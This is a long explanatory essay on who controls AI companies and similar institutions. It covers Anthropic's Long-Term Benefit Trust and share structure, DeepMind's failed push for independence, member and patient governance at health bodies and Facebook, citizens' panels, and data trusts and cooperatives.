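Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, like those some nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

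DeepMind had little to bargain with. It had sold all its shares, it was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent had written off £1.1 billion of its debt. Its researchers could have left, but Google would still have owned the work they had done. For Google, giving up control would have meant giving away a laboratory it had paid for, with no particular recipient.

Anthropic's founders started much earlier. Anthropic says they wrote the first version of its trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for the company's first investment round in 2021. Later investors had to accept the arrangement if they wanted to invest. Google, now one of Anthropic's largest investors, holds shares without ordinary voting rights. It accepted a limit on its power at Anthropic that it had refused to accept at its own subsidiary.

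### How Anthropic's trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its trustees must weigh the company's mission against the interests of shareholders and other people, just as the directors of a public benefit corporation do. The trust therefore does not give safety absolute priority, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so in safety and security decisions.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND research institute, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees may have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. In the Harvard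 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust compared these elections to the way hospital directors choose new directors.

The trust has often been short of trustees. Matheny and Christiano had both left by the spring of 2024, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the company's charter, criticized the lack of replacements. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining Shah and the national security expert Richard Fontaine, bringing the number of trustees to three. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined by September.

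The trust elects most of the board through a single share, called Class T. The trustees can also use the share to remove the directors they chose, but it has no vote on ordinary shareholder business. Anthropic phased in the power to elect directors. At first the trust could choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as the company raised money or fixed dates passed. The number rose to its present four when the board grew to seven.

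The charter in force before the listing also protected this majority if the board grew. Unless the trust agreed otherwise, at least half of any added seats had to go to its nominees. Adding two seats would have given it at least five of nine, and adding four would have given it at least six of 11.

Zvi Mowshowitz, reading the filing for Anthropic's share sale, noted that one seat in the trust's majority is "trickier" than the others. The trust does not choose that director alone. If it needs somebody else's agreement to fill the seat, it can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors.

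Founder LLC holds Anthropic's single Class F share, and the seven co-founders decide by majority how to use its 50.1% of the ordinary vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) reports that this vote would settle the board seats of Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and board chair, and one other director. Founders who quit, die or sell too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC, and the share starts to lose its power once two or fewer founders remain.

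Public investors own Class A shares, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and partners such as Google own non-voting Class N shares. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters but no financial rights. Mowshowitz explains that the number of Class E shares depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity.

### What the trustees cannot do

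Anthropic's trustees do not run the company and, according to NDTV Profit, cannot dismiss Amodei directly. To remove him, they would have to persuade the directors they appoint, or replace those directors with people willing to do it. The trustees also cannot veto a model release, a power that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has. Under the earlier charter, they were entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions but could not block them.

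They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse to protect a customer's confidential data, or if the request would clearly take unreasonable effort. Fried and Reiter add that, before the listing, board decisions on a private list could require the votes of at least 61% of the directors. The trust's appointees, with four of seven seats (57%), would have needed one more vote for those decisions.

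Anthropic intended the trust for extreme cases, such as a choice between testing a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market, and not for managing its daily business. It argued in 2023 that commercial success and public benefit usually go together, because a company needs revenue to study the most capable models. It introduced the trust's powers gradually because, it said, a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

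### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch and think it is the main reason the arrangement might last, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. They accept that fear of removal also makes trustees less likely to protect the public.

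*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the board, or six of seven directors, so the trust's appointees could block a change. But it warned that the real weakness might be in the trust's separate agreement with the company, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. In a June 2026 headline, Gioino gave that veto to Wall Street. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, public investors could not take away the trustees' power on their own.

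If the trust's directors voted four to three to dismiss Amodei over a dangerous release, Anthropic's founders and employees might be able to reverse the decision by voting. OpenAI's employees reversed a similar decision by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees have less to gain personally than OpenAI's did, because their votes depend on shares pledged to charity, though many also own ordinary stock. The power to reverse such a decision will disappear when the founders' share does. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for the foreseeable future and the trust to run it after most of them have gone.

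### Doubts about the trust, and replies to them

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that a trust meant to resist people with enormous sums at stake could easily be too weak, even if nobody intended it to be. After reading the charter, he was slightly reassured because he found no obvious trap, but too much still depended on documents he couldn't see.

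Defenders reply that electing a majority of the board is a stronger power than advising it, and that a binding mechanism matters most after today's leaders have left. These points are fair, but the founders' vote weakens them for now, because the trust was partly meant to restrain the founders and will have its greatest freedom only when most of them have left.

Anthropic responds that its founders are themselves guardians of the mission. According to its filing, they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The company can also point to revenue it has given up by choosing not to build image and video generators and by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. But the founders could have made the same choices without a trust.

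In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use their majority. Nobody knows, because the two groups have had no public dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise to pause work on dangerous models, saying that it would not hold back if a competitor released a comparable one. Nothing public shows whether the trustees agreed, objected or were asked.

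Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Most of its members have run charities or public institutions. That experience suits their main job of picking directors, and the trust can ask the company for expert help. But their experience is less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous when the company's experts say it is not.

Anthropic has planned for some ways the structure could fail. Reuters' account of the filing, carried by KSL, says that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board in one year. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules even if the Class T share passed to someone who would misuse it. For now, the trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, which exempts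 it from some rules on independent directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Fried told Gioino in an interview that others might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. So far they haven't. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of the best-known people to leave OpenAI, both founded AI companies without such guardians.

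| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who profits | Who can remove the trustees or guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation, with 77% of the votes; employees elect some | The foundation and other shareholders | The foundation's own board; the Danish regulator in serious cases |
| Hershey | The trust | The school and other shareholders | The trustees themselves, or a court |
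| The Guardian | The Scott Trust | Nobody; surpluses go back into journalism | The trust's own board |
| Mozilla | The Mozilla Foundation | The foundation | The foundation's own board, or a court |
| Raspberry Pi | Shareholders, of whom the charity is the largest | The charity and other shareholders | The charity; its regulator in cases of misconduct |
| Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | Mostly the independent directors | Unilever | The independent directors, who chose their successors |
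| DeepMind | Google, which refused a separate structure | Alphabet's shareholders | There are no trustees |
| Anthropic | The trust for four of seven seats, one of them not alone; the founders' vote for the rest | Public investors, partners, founders and staff | Fellow trustees each year; founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

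## Patients, members and users as governors

Trustees who choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do, need not answer to the people they serve. Member governance lets people help govern an organization because they use it, work for it or live near it, without having to buy shares.

An organization can give its patients, members or users very different amounts of power. Members who elect a board can replace directors who ignore them, but they don't make the decisions. Patients or workers who sit on a board vote on the budget and the choice of chief executive, though they may not have been elected. People consulted through surveys or advisory panels can't make managers act on their views. In 2025, OpenAI's advisory commission recommended only consultation.

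### Group Health Cooperative

Farmers' groups, unions and consumer cooperatives set up Group Health Cooperative in Seattle in the 1940s. It combined an insurer with its own doctors and clinics, and its members elected the board. Early critics called it radical and socialist, according to *Group Health to hold crucial vote on Kaiser acquisition Saturday* in Becker's Hospital Review.

In December 2015 Group Health's board proposed selling the cooperative to Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit whose members do not elect its directors. The sale needed the members' approval, but fewer than 5% of the 590,000 members had registered to vote. The bylaws required members to register at least 60 days before a special meeting, and the board announced the deal 57 days before it. A spokeswoman confirmed that it was too late to register for the vote, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Group Health members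 won’t be eligible to vote on acquisition*.

Group Health's members approved its takeover by Kaiser Permanente by 8,824 votes to 1,586, according to California Healthline's *Kaiser Permanente-Group Health $1.8B Deal To Move Forward After Seattle Cooperative’s Vote*. About 39% of the 27,000 registered members voted, a respectable turnout. But the 8,824 who voted yes were only 1.5% of all members (some of whom were children), and their vote ended every member's right to elect the board. Kaiser took over in 2017 and paid about $1.8 billion to endow a new community foundation.

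The members could have blocked the sale, which needed two-thirds of the votes. About 2,800 more votes against would have been enough, and more than 16,000 registered members did not vote. Opponents complained that they had too little information to decide, and members who wanted to become voting members after hearing of the sale were too late.

### Patient majorities at American health centers

About 1,400 community health centers treat more than 30 million Americans a year, most of them on low incomes. To receive federal grants, a center must by law give patients at least 51% of the seats on its board. The board must have between nine and 25 members, meet monthly, approve the budget, decide on services and opening hours, and choose the director. No more than half of the non-patient members may earn over 10% of their income from health care.

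The law does not require patients to elect these directors, and a patient majority on the board may not be typical of the people the center serves. A lawyer who visited the center's dentist last year counts as a patient. In 2013 the health policy researcher Brad Wright found that only a minority of board members resembled their center's typical patient, and his interviews confirmed a wide social gap between the patients on the boards and the patients they represented. People with insecure jobs or small children find it harder to attend monthly meetings.

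It is difficult to tell what difference these boards make. Health centers compare well with private practices on many measures of care, but they also receive grants that private practices do not. The rule covers almost every center, so researchers have few similar centers without a patient majority for comparison. The centers do show that ordinary users can hold a majority on more than a thousand working boards. However, each board governs a local clinic whose services patients can judge firsthand, such as whether it opens on Saturdays.

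### Governors of English hospitals

England has tried elections on a much larger scale. Since 2004, many National Health Service (NHS) hospitals have become foundation trusts, which are public bodies with more freedom from central government. These trusts provide health care and, despite their name, do not hold a company's votes. Local residents, patients and staff can join as members and elect governors.

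The governors appoint the chair and the non-executive directors, who supervise the managers running the hospital. They can also block a merger, or a plan to raise the hospital's income from outside the NHS by 5% or more. This veto is fairly close to the powers a mission guardian might want over an AI company's commercial plans.

Turnout in governor elections has fallen. It averaged 48% in 2004 and 25% in 2010, according to *Current practice in NHS foundation trust member recruitment and engagement* (2011), published by Monitor, the trusts' regulator. Berry's *10 years after NHS Foundation Trusts were created* (2014) examined 364 elections from 2013 and found an average turnout of 20.4%. Half of the elections had no more candidates than seats, so nobody voted. In one contest for a governor to represent young patients, four candidates stood and three people voted. Turnout in a more recent Cambridge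 election was 16.2%, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Governor elections results 2025* (2025).

Few people become members. University Hospitals Birmingham once enrolled its patients automatically and had about 100,000 members. When it asked them in 2007 to confirm that they wanted to belong, 18,000 remained. Governors at King's College Hospital in London answer to about 20,000 members, while the hospital treats a million patients a year, according to *Labour must not weaken democratic accountability in the NHS* (LabourList, 2026), written by one of its governors.

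Accounts of the governors' influence vary by source. In Monitor's survey, 80% of trusts said their governors represented the local community fairly or very effectively, but the trusts were judging their own arrangements. *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, a study of 15 English health providers, describes accountability through governors as generally perceived to be weak. The LabourList article gives the example of a governor who photographed parking problems for nine months until the hospital fixed them, which was useful but probably did not require an elected council.

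*Beyond Councils of Governors* (2026), a briefing by NHS Providers, the membership organization for NHS trusts, draws on a meeting of chairs, directors and other staff. They thought governors were most useful for checking on the board, especially over appointments and executive pay, and weaker at gathering patients' views. Some said governors' reports disappeared into a "black hole", and much depended on whether the board wanted to listen.

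### The plan to abolish the governors

In 2025, the government's 10-year health plan proposed dropping the requirement for governors. The Health Bill would remove the legal role of both members and governors. The health secretary would then appoint about 143 chairs and 1,000 non-executive directors. A hospital could still consult patients however it liked, but it could not keep a council with the present powers.

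Karin Smyth, the health minister who defended the change in committee, said that hospitals needed more flexible ways to hear from patients, and that governors' reviews of major plans duplicated the work of national officials. The government's equality assessment, *Health Bill* (2026), reports complaints that governors got in the way of difficult but necessary decisions or pursued issues that mattered to them personally. It also concedes that evidence on who governors are is limited.

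Opponents reply that weak governors need more power. In the debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026), the Conservative Caroline Johnson said hospitals would be "looking up to the Minister rather than out to local communities". The Labour member Peter Prinsley said governors had told him they were disappointed by how little influence they had, and that he knew of no case where they had particularly changed what a hospital did. Those who met at NHS Providers would have preferred reform, and feared that advisory panels without legal powers might "lack teeth".

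The bill has passed the House of Commons and was still before a House of Lords committee in late November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Health Bill*, 2026). The government wants it to become law by 1 April 2027 (NHS Providers). Until then the governors keep their powers.

If the bill passes, patients will lose an elected council, but they can still vote out the government that appoints the directors. If a private AI company abolished its users' vote, they would have no similar recourse, because the power would return to its shareholders, founders or trustees.

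### Facebook's votes

After an outcry over its terms of use in 2009, Facebook gave its users a vote on changes to its main policies. A proposed change went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 substantive comments. The result bound the company only if more than 30% of active users took part, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). Users could not elect directors or propose policies.

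In the first vote, in April 2009, about 75% of voters preferred Facebook's new governing documents to the old ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Turnout was 0.32%, far below the threshold, but Facebook adopted the new documents anyway. Facebook said it would consider lowering the threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, but the threshold was still 30% three years later.

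In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes and to share users' data with companies it owned, such as Instagram. More than 20,000 comments triggered a final ballot. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. He said the company had publicized the vote by email and in users' news feeds. Because turnout was below 30%, the result was only advisory, and Facebook made the changes.

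| Vote | Electorate | Votes cast | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Health sale, 2016 | 27,000 registered members | 10,410 | 39% |
| NHS governors, 2013 sample | Members of 60 trusts | Varied | 20.4% on average |
| Facebook, April 2009 | About 200 million users | Over 600,000 | 0.32% |
| Facebook, June 2012 | About 900 million users | 342,632 | 0.038% |
| Facebook, December 2012 | Over 1 billion users | 668,872 | 0.067% |

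The health bodies had higher turnout partly because they counted only people who had signed up. Birmingham's hospital trust had 11,815 public members in an area of 977,364 people when Monitor studied it. At the average turnout for 2010, about 2,950 of them would have voted, or 0.3% of residents, which is almost exactly Facebook's turnout in 2009.

Facebook accepted a tiny turnout when voters agreed with the company but enforced its turnout threshold when they disagreed. Researchers had called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the threshold and the one-week voting period were both hard to meet, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. But the company had a fair reason for the threshold, since without one fewer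 than 600,000 people would have set the rules for a billion.

### Committees and seats for AI workers

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, proposes that AI companies share power with their staff and the public. OpenAI and Anthropic could set up worker-run committees with a say in decisions that managers usually make. The committees would include support staff and people who check the quality of models, as well as star engineers. *Shared Code* also cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it listed in 2021.

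OpenAI's staff already have power because they can threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. A committee could let them object to a release without putting their jobs at risk. English hospitals offer some support for this. Participants at the NHS Providers meeting said that staff governors gave early warning of pressure on the wards during the Covid pandemic. But staff seats were also the least likely to be contested, with 53% of staff elections uncontested in Monitor's data.

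In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Shareholders can still outvote the staff side, because they can choose the chair, who has a second vote if the board ties. A similar board at an AI company would give staff plenty of information and influence, but not control.

The main difficulty, as the proposal acknowledges, is that a few elite employees stand to make a great deal of money and may not act in the public interest. Anthropic's Class E shares, whose votes depend on stock pledged to charity, partly address this. A committee could also reserve seats for staff who own no shares. Even so, the committee would not represent most of the people AI might harm, because they do not work on AI.

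### A public panel with a decisive share

One argument for publishing powerful AI models is that it takes control away from a few companies. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models may become too dangerous to publish, since nobody can recall a model once it is out. They recommend democratic oversight of AI decisions as a safer way to get some of the same benefit.

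The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a council of experts and members of the public, with rotating membership. It could advise the company, make binding decisions on contentious issues, or hold a seat on the board. Juries could also score how harmful a model's behavior is when experts cannot agree on a limit. An outside organization could hold a golden share that lets it stop certain violations of the company's mission.

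Combining the two ideas would produce a public panel, chosen by election or by lot, that holds the decisive share. This would go well beyond what companies have tried. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a test model on the results. The participants shaped how that model behaved but had no power over the company.

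### A chatbot with a billion users

Suppose a chatbot company lets its billion users, with one account each, elect the panel. If turnout matched the rate in Facebook's December 2012 vote, about 670,000 people would vote, and a candidate could win a two-way race with about 335,000 votes, or one user in 3,000. At the 2009 rate, 3.2 million would vote and 1.6 million votes could win.

A much smaller group could change a close result. If the 670,000 voters split 52% to 48%, about 27,000 more votes for the losing side could reverse the outcome. A large company could find that many supporters among its own employees, and a government or a group of enthusiasts could do so even more easily. Fake accounts would make this easier unless the company checked every voter's identity, which many users would dislike. A 30% turnout threshold would protect against such groups, but it would require 300 million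 votes, and Facebook never received even a million.

Users who care how a company is run may still have good reasons not to vote. Someone who spends an hour reading about the candidates has almost no chance of changing the outcome, and can switch to another chatbot in a minute. Earlier surveys by Electoral Reform Research, one of the election specialists behind Monitor's report, found that hospital members who did not vote often said they did not know the candidates. Hardly anyone in an electorate of a billion users would know the candidates.

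A harder problem is how to represent people who never chose the product. Suppose the panel must decide whether the chatbot should give more help with hacking, which many users want for legitimate security work. An attacker might use that help to attack the water supply of a city of 100,000 people. If the city's residents use the chatbot at the world's average rate, about 88,000 of them would have no vote. Of the 12,000 who could vote, eight would do so at Facebook's 2012 turnout.

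Hospital elections partly avoid this by letting residents vote whether or not they have been patients. A hospital serves a definite area, so it is fairly clear who counts as a resident. For a company whose model could cause harm anywhere, the same approach would give everyone a vote.

### Choosing by lot

Choosing a panel at random from the world's adults would avoid much of this. If about one person in eight uses the chatbot, a panel of 150 would have roughly 18 or 19 users and more than 130 non-users. The chance that it included even one of the 335,000 people who could win the election would be less than 1%. Each member would also have a reason to read the documents, since one vote in 150 can matter.

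A city that lost its water supply in an attack would almost certainly have no resident on the panel. But most members would know that the next attack could hit their own town, so they would have reason to weigh the risk as that city's residents would. Users with a strong interest in looser rules would have to persuade them.

Governments have used citizens' panels for difficult questions. In 2016 Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens, selected to reflect the population, which recommended legalizing abortion. Voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a permanent citizens' council, whose members come from earlier assemblies chosen by lot. But these panels advised elected politicians and did not control a company.

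When members are selected by lot, most people invited decline, and those who accept tend to be more interested in politics. Organizers can correct for age, sex and education, but not easily for interest in politics. Paying members well and covering child care would help more than having them serve unpaid, as English governors do. Members would also depend on briefings, and if the company wrote them, it could steer the result. Bribery would be tempting too, because 150 people would hold a veto over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

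Defenders of elections can fairly reply that voters can remove a representative who betrays them, while members chosen by lot leave when their service ends without having to face voters. Members of Group Health turned out in reasonable numbers when something important was at stake, so a rarely used vote may still restrain a board. That restraint works best where voters have signed up in advance and can find out quickly what the board is doing.

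An AI company could reduce these weaknesses by narrowing the panel's task. The English participants valued their governors most for their work on appointments and pay, which does not require specialist knowledge of medicine. A panel could likewise approve or dismiss the directors or trustees responsible for safety and leave decisions about individual releases to them. It could meet a few times a year, with its own staff and a budget the company could not cut. Members could question candidates in person and veto an appointment without having to judge whether a model could help an attacker.

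## Data trusts and data cooperatives

An elected panel at a chatbot company would have only the powers the company gave it. Some lawyers and computer scientists would rather build on rights people already have. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask a company for the data it holds on them, move some of it elsewhere, object to some uses and sometimes have it erased. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

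Few people use these rights on their own. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), cite a study in which some large organizations said they had never received a request for access, although the right had existed for more than 15 years. People who did ask often got incomplete answers. A company can ignore one persistent customer much more easily than a million acting together. Data trusts and data cooperatives are two ways to organize those customers.

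### How a data trust would work

In a data trust, trustees manage data, or rights over it, under a legal duty to the people concerned. Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor, and Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, propose that trustees hold rights over data, because they doubt that anyone can own personal data the way they own a house. They instead compare it to a river, whose water a landowner on the bank may use but may not withhold from people downstream.

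Suppose 50,000 people with diabetes wear glucose monitors and set up a trust:

1. Each person gives the trustees her rights to obtain, move and erase her monitor's data. She can keep the data itself on her own device.
2. The trust's founding terms set out what the trustees may do. One trust might give data to university researchers for free, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible.
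3. The trustees collect the data from the monitor's maker and negotiate with anyone who wants to use it. They need to consult members only if the terms require it.
4. The trustees owe the members undivided loyalty. They may draw a fee but may not profit from the trust. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly.
5. A member who dislikes their decisions moves her rights to a different trust.

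The law gives people weaker rights over their data than this plan requires. A company has a month to answer a request for data, while Delacroix and Lawrence wanted computers to answer within milliseconds. The right to move data covers only data the person provided, and only if the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. Companies can also refuse to erase data if they have an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it, and when they can refuse, trustees have little leverage over them.

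Trustees also have to check that a member has the right to share the data. A DNA sample, unlike a glucose reading, also reveals information about the member's siblings and children, who may not have joined.

### How a data cooperative would work

In a data cooperative, members, rather than trustees, govern the pooled data. In *Data Cooperatives*, Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025) would reserve the name for organizations that follow the seven principles of the international cooperative movement, which include voluntary membership and democratic control.

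If the same 50,000 people formed a cooperative, they would store their readings with it and elect a board. Each member could decide whether to join each study. Researchers or companies would pay for access, and members would vote on whether to share the income or spend it on the service. The managers' first loyalty would be to the cooperative, according to *Data cooperative*, an article in Internet Policy Review. They could therefore accept a deal that some members disliked, although members could vote them out.

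Members should be able to withdraw their data at any time, which is possible only if no customer has a copy. In an approach developed at MIT, customers send their questions to the cooperative, which runs the analysis itself and returns the answers. A drug company could learn the average glucose level of members over 60 without seeing anyone's readings.

### Unions and company promises

A data union bargains with an outside company on its members' behalf, for example over pay or privacy, and need not store any data. Mendonça and colleagues distinguish it from a cooperative by this focus on outside negotiations, though one organization could act as both.

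A company may also promise to look after people's data itself. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital group in London gave DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, without asking them, to test an app that warns doctors of kidney damage. Britain's data regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospital group had broken the law. DeepMind had appointed a panel of outside reviewers and promised to keep the records separate from Google's products. When it announced in late 2018 that its health team would move to Google, the patients had no trustee who could object, and the panel came to an end.

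| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Data union | Company's own promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people hand over | Rights over their data | Data, with permission to use it | Authority to negotiate | Data |
| Who decides | Independent trustees, within the trust's terms | Members, or a board they elect | Negotiators, on members' instructions | The company |
| Duty owed | Undivided loyalty to the members | Managers' care and loyalty to the cooperative | Whatever its rules and local law require | Its own terms and privacy law |
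| Who is paid | Trustees may draw a fee; other income follows the trust's terms | The cooperative, which may share its income | Mainly the members | The company |
| How a person leaves | Moves her rights to another trust | Withdraws permission and resigns | Withdraws her authority | Closes her account and asks for erasure |

Some legal scholars want technology companies to owe their users a legal duty of loyalty. Delacroix and Lawrence reject this because a company that earns money from people's data has a conflict of interest, much like a doctor who owns shares in the company whose drugs she prescribes.

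### Few working examples

van Geuns and Brandusescu (2020), in *What Does it Mean?*, a study for Mozilla, compiled a database of more than 110 initiatives that tried new ways of governing data. They covered seven approaches, including shared collections such as Wikipedia, so only some of the 110 are trusts or cooperatives. They found so few data trusts that their featured example was OpenCorporates, a database of companies under a trust's oversight, which they admitted did not fit their definition.

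*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), by Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, used a survey to look for real data trusts more directly. It drew 45 responses, 22 of them from people who ran projects. It listed six functions of a data trust, such as pooling data, negotiating its use and appointing expert trustees. Seven projects claimed all six, but the researchers concluded that none performed them all through one organization. Appointing trustees was the least common function. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in Europe, so the survey could have missed projects elsewhere.

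The Open Data Institute ran three government-funded British data trust pilots in 2018 and 2019, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and energy and parking data in the London borough of Greenwich. The lawyers who advised the pilots thought trust law unsuitable, largely because data could not be a trust's property. Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, replied that a trust could hold people's rights over data instead, as Delacroix and Lawrence also argue. No court seems to have settled the question. In 2022 a separate program, the Data Trusts Initiative, chose three more British pilots, including one in the fishing town of Brixham and one for family doctors' records.

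The best-known proposal for a data trust failed in Toronto. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was chosen to plan a new waterfront district with sensors in its streets and buildings. In response to fears of surveillance, it proposed a "civic data trust", an independent body that would have to approve any data collection in the district, including by Sidewalk Labs. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in October 2018 after learning that other companies might not have to remove identifying details when they collected data.

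Sidewalk later renamed the body the "urban data trust" and acknowledged that it would not be a trust in the legal sense, so residents would have had no trustee to sue for disloyalty. In 2019 the company gave up the idea under pressure from Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land. It left the whole project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty. A basic weakness of the proposal was that the company that wanted the data had designed the body meant to restrain it.

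Data cooperatives have a slightly better record than data trusts. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people store their health data, decide which research projects may use it, and change their minds later. It charges its members a fee and hopes to earn money from research. People can hold an account without becoming members, so some of the people whose data it holds may have no vote. *Data cooperative* suggests that health cooperatives may be the largest and most successful data cooperatives so far, but doubts that anyone knows whether the model is financially viable.

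Other cooperatives serve narrower groups. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, collected data from ride-hailing drivers, showed them what they really earned, and sold traffic data to city agencies. GISC does something similar for farmers. The Good Data, a British cooperative, set out to sell its members' browsing data and lend the proceeds to people in poor countries, but it dissolved. Cooperatives need many members before their data is worth buying, but they have little to offer the first ones. Commercial platforms solve this by spending investors' money on a free service.

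When a data cooperative closes, somebody still has to delete its members' records or take them over. *Data cooperative* lists this among the questions the movement has yet to answer.

### The European register

The EU tried to create a market for such organizations with its Data Governance Act of 2022, which regulates "data intermediation services" that connect people or companies that hold data with those that want to use it. These include the services of data cooperatives. Providers must notify a national authority and stay neutral, so they may charge for arranging an exchange but may not use the data for their own purposes. They must also run the service through a separate legal entity.

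The EU had expected between 100 and 150 providers of data intermediation services to register. By November 2025 only 27 had, according to a European Commission staff document. The European Commission's *EU register of data intermediation services* listed 33 providers in eight countries in May 2026, including 12 in France and ten in the Netherlands. Several, such as Space Data Marketplace, appear to trade mainly in business data, and the list does not show how many are cooperatives. Two French providers have "DataTrust" in their names, though the name alone does not make them trusts.

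The law also created a register for charities that collect donated data. In March 2025 the register had one entry, Datalog, an association in Barcelona. People can give Datalog data on their energy use and travel, according to the Spanish government's open-data site (datos.gob.es, 2026).

Governments are partly to blame. In May 2024 the Commission began legal action against 18 member states that had not told it which authority would supervise these services, and six still had not done so by November 2025. Providers also complained about the rules. Half of those who responded at a meeting of the EU's expert board said the requirement for a separate legal entity was especially burdensome. Others said they could not make money while the law restricted them from adding to the data or analyzing it across industries.

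In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify several digital laws. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move the remaining provisions into another law. A draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would make registration voluntary and let a provider separate intermediation from its other services without setting up a second company.

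The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament still had to agree its own before the two could negotiate. A draft by two parliamentary committees included new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

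EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the plan shifts power to the companies that hold data and weakens the safeguards meant to make intermediaries trustworthy. The objection is reasonable, because a provider that also sells analysis has a reason to favor the buyers. But strict rules protect few people if only 33 organizations are willing to follow them.

The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), drawing on the privacy group noyb, reports that the Council's text would generally let companies process personal data for AI without asking for consent. The data would include old chats and social media posts, and data on people who never used the company's products. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called the change "digital expropriation". People would keep a right to object in specific cases.

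If this becomes law, trustees could no longer use their strongest threat, refusing consent for everyone they represent, though they could still object on behalf of all their members at once. The law might also cover less data. Noyb fears that it would often exclude tracking numbers and similar codes, whereas Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add a rule on when a person is identifiable.

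### How much an AI developer needs any one group

Withdrawing data gives people less leverage than a strike, because an employer cannot use work that nobody does, but a company can copy data and use the copy indefinitely. If a member withdraws from a trust, a developer may have to delete her file, but a model already trained on it will usually keep what it learned. MIT's method of sending the question to the data would not help much either, because a developer could train a model on a cooperative's computers, leave every record there, and still take away the finished model.

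Developers have also collected much of what they need. They have years of web pages, and their own users supply new conversations every day.

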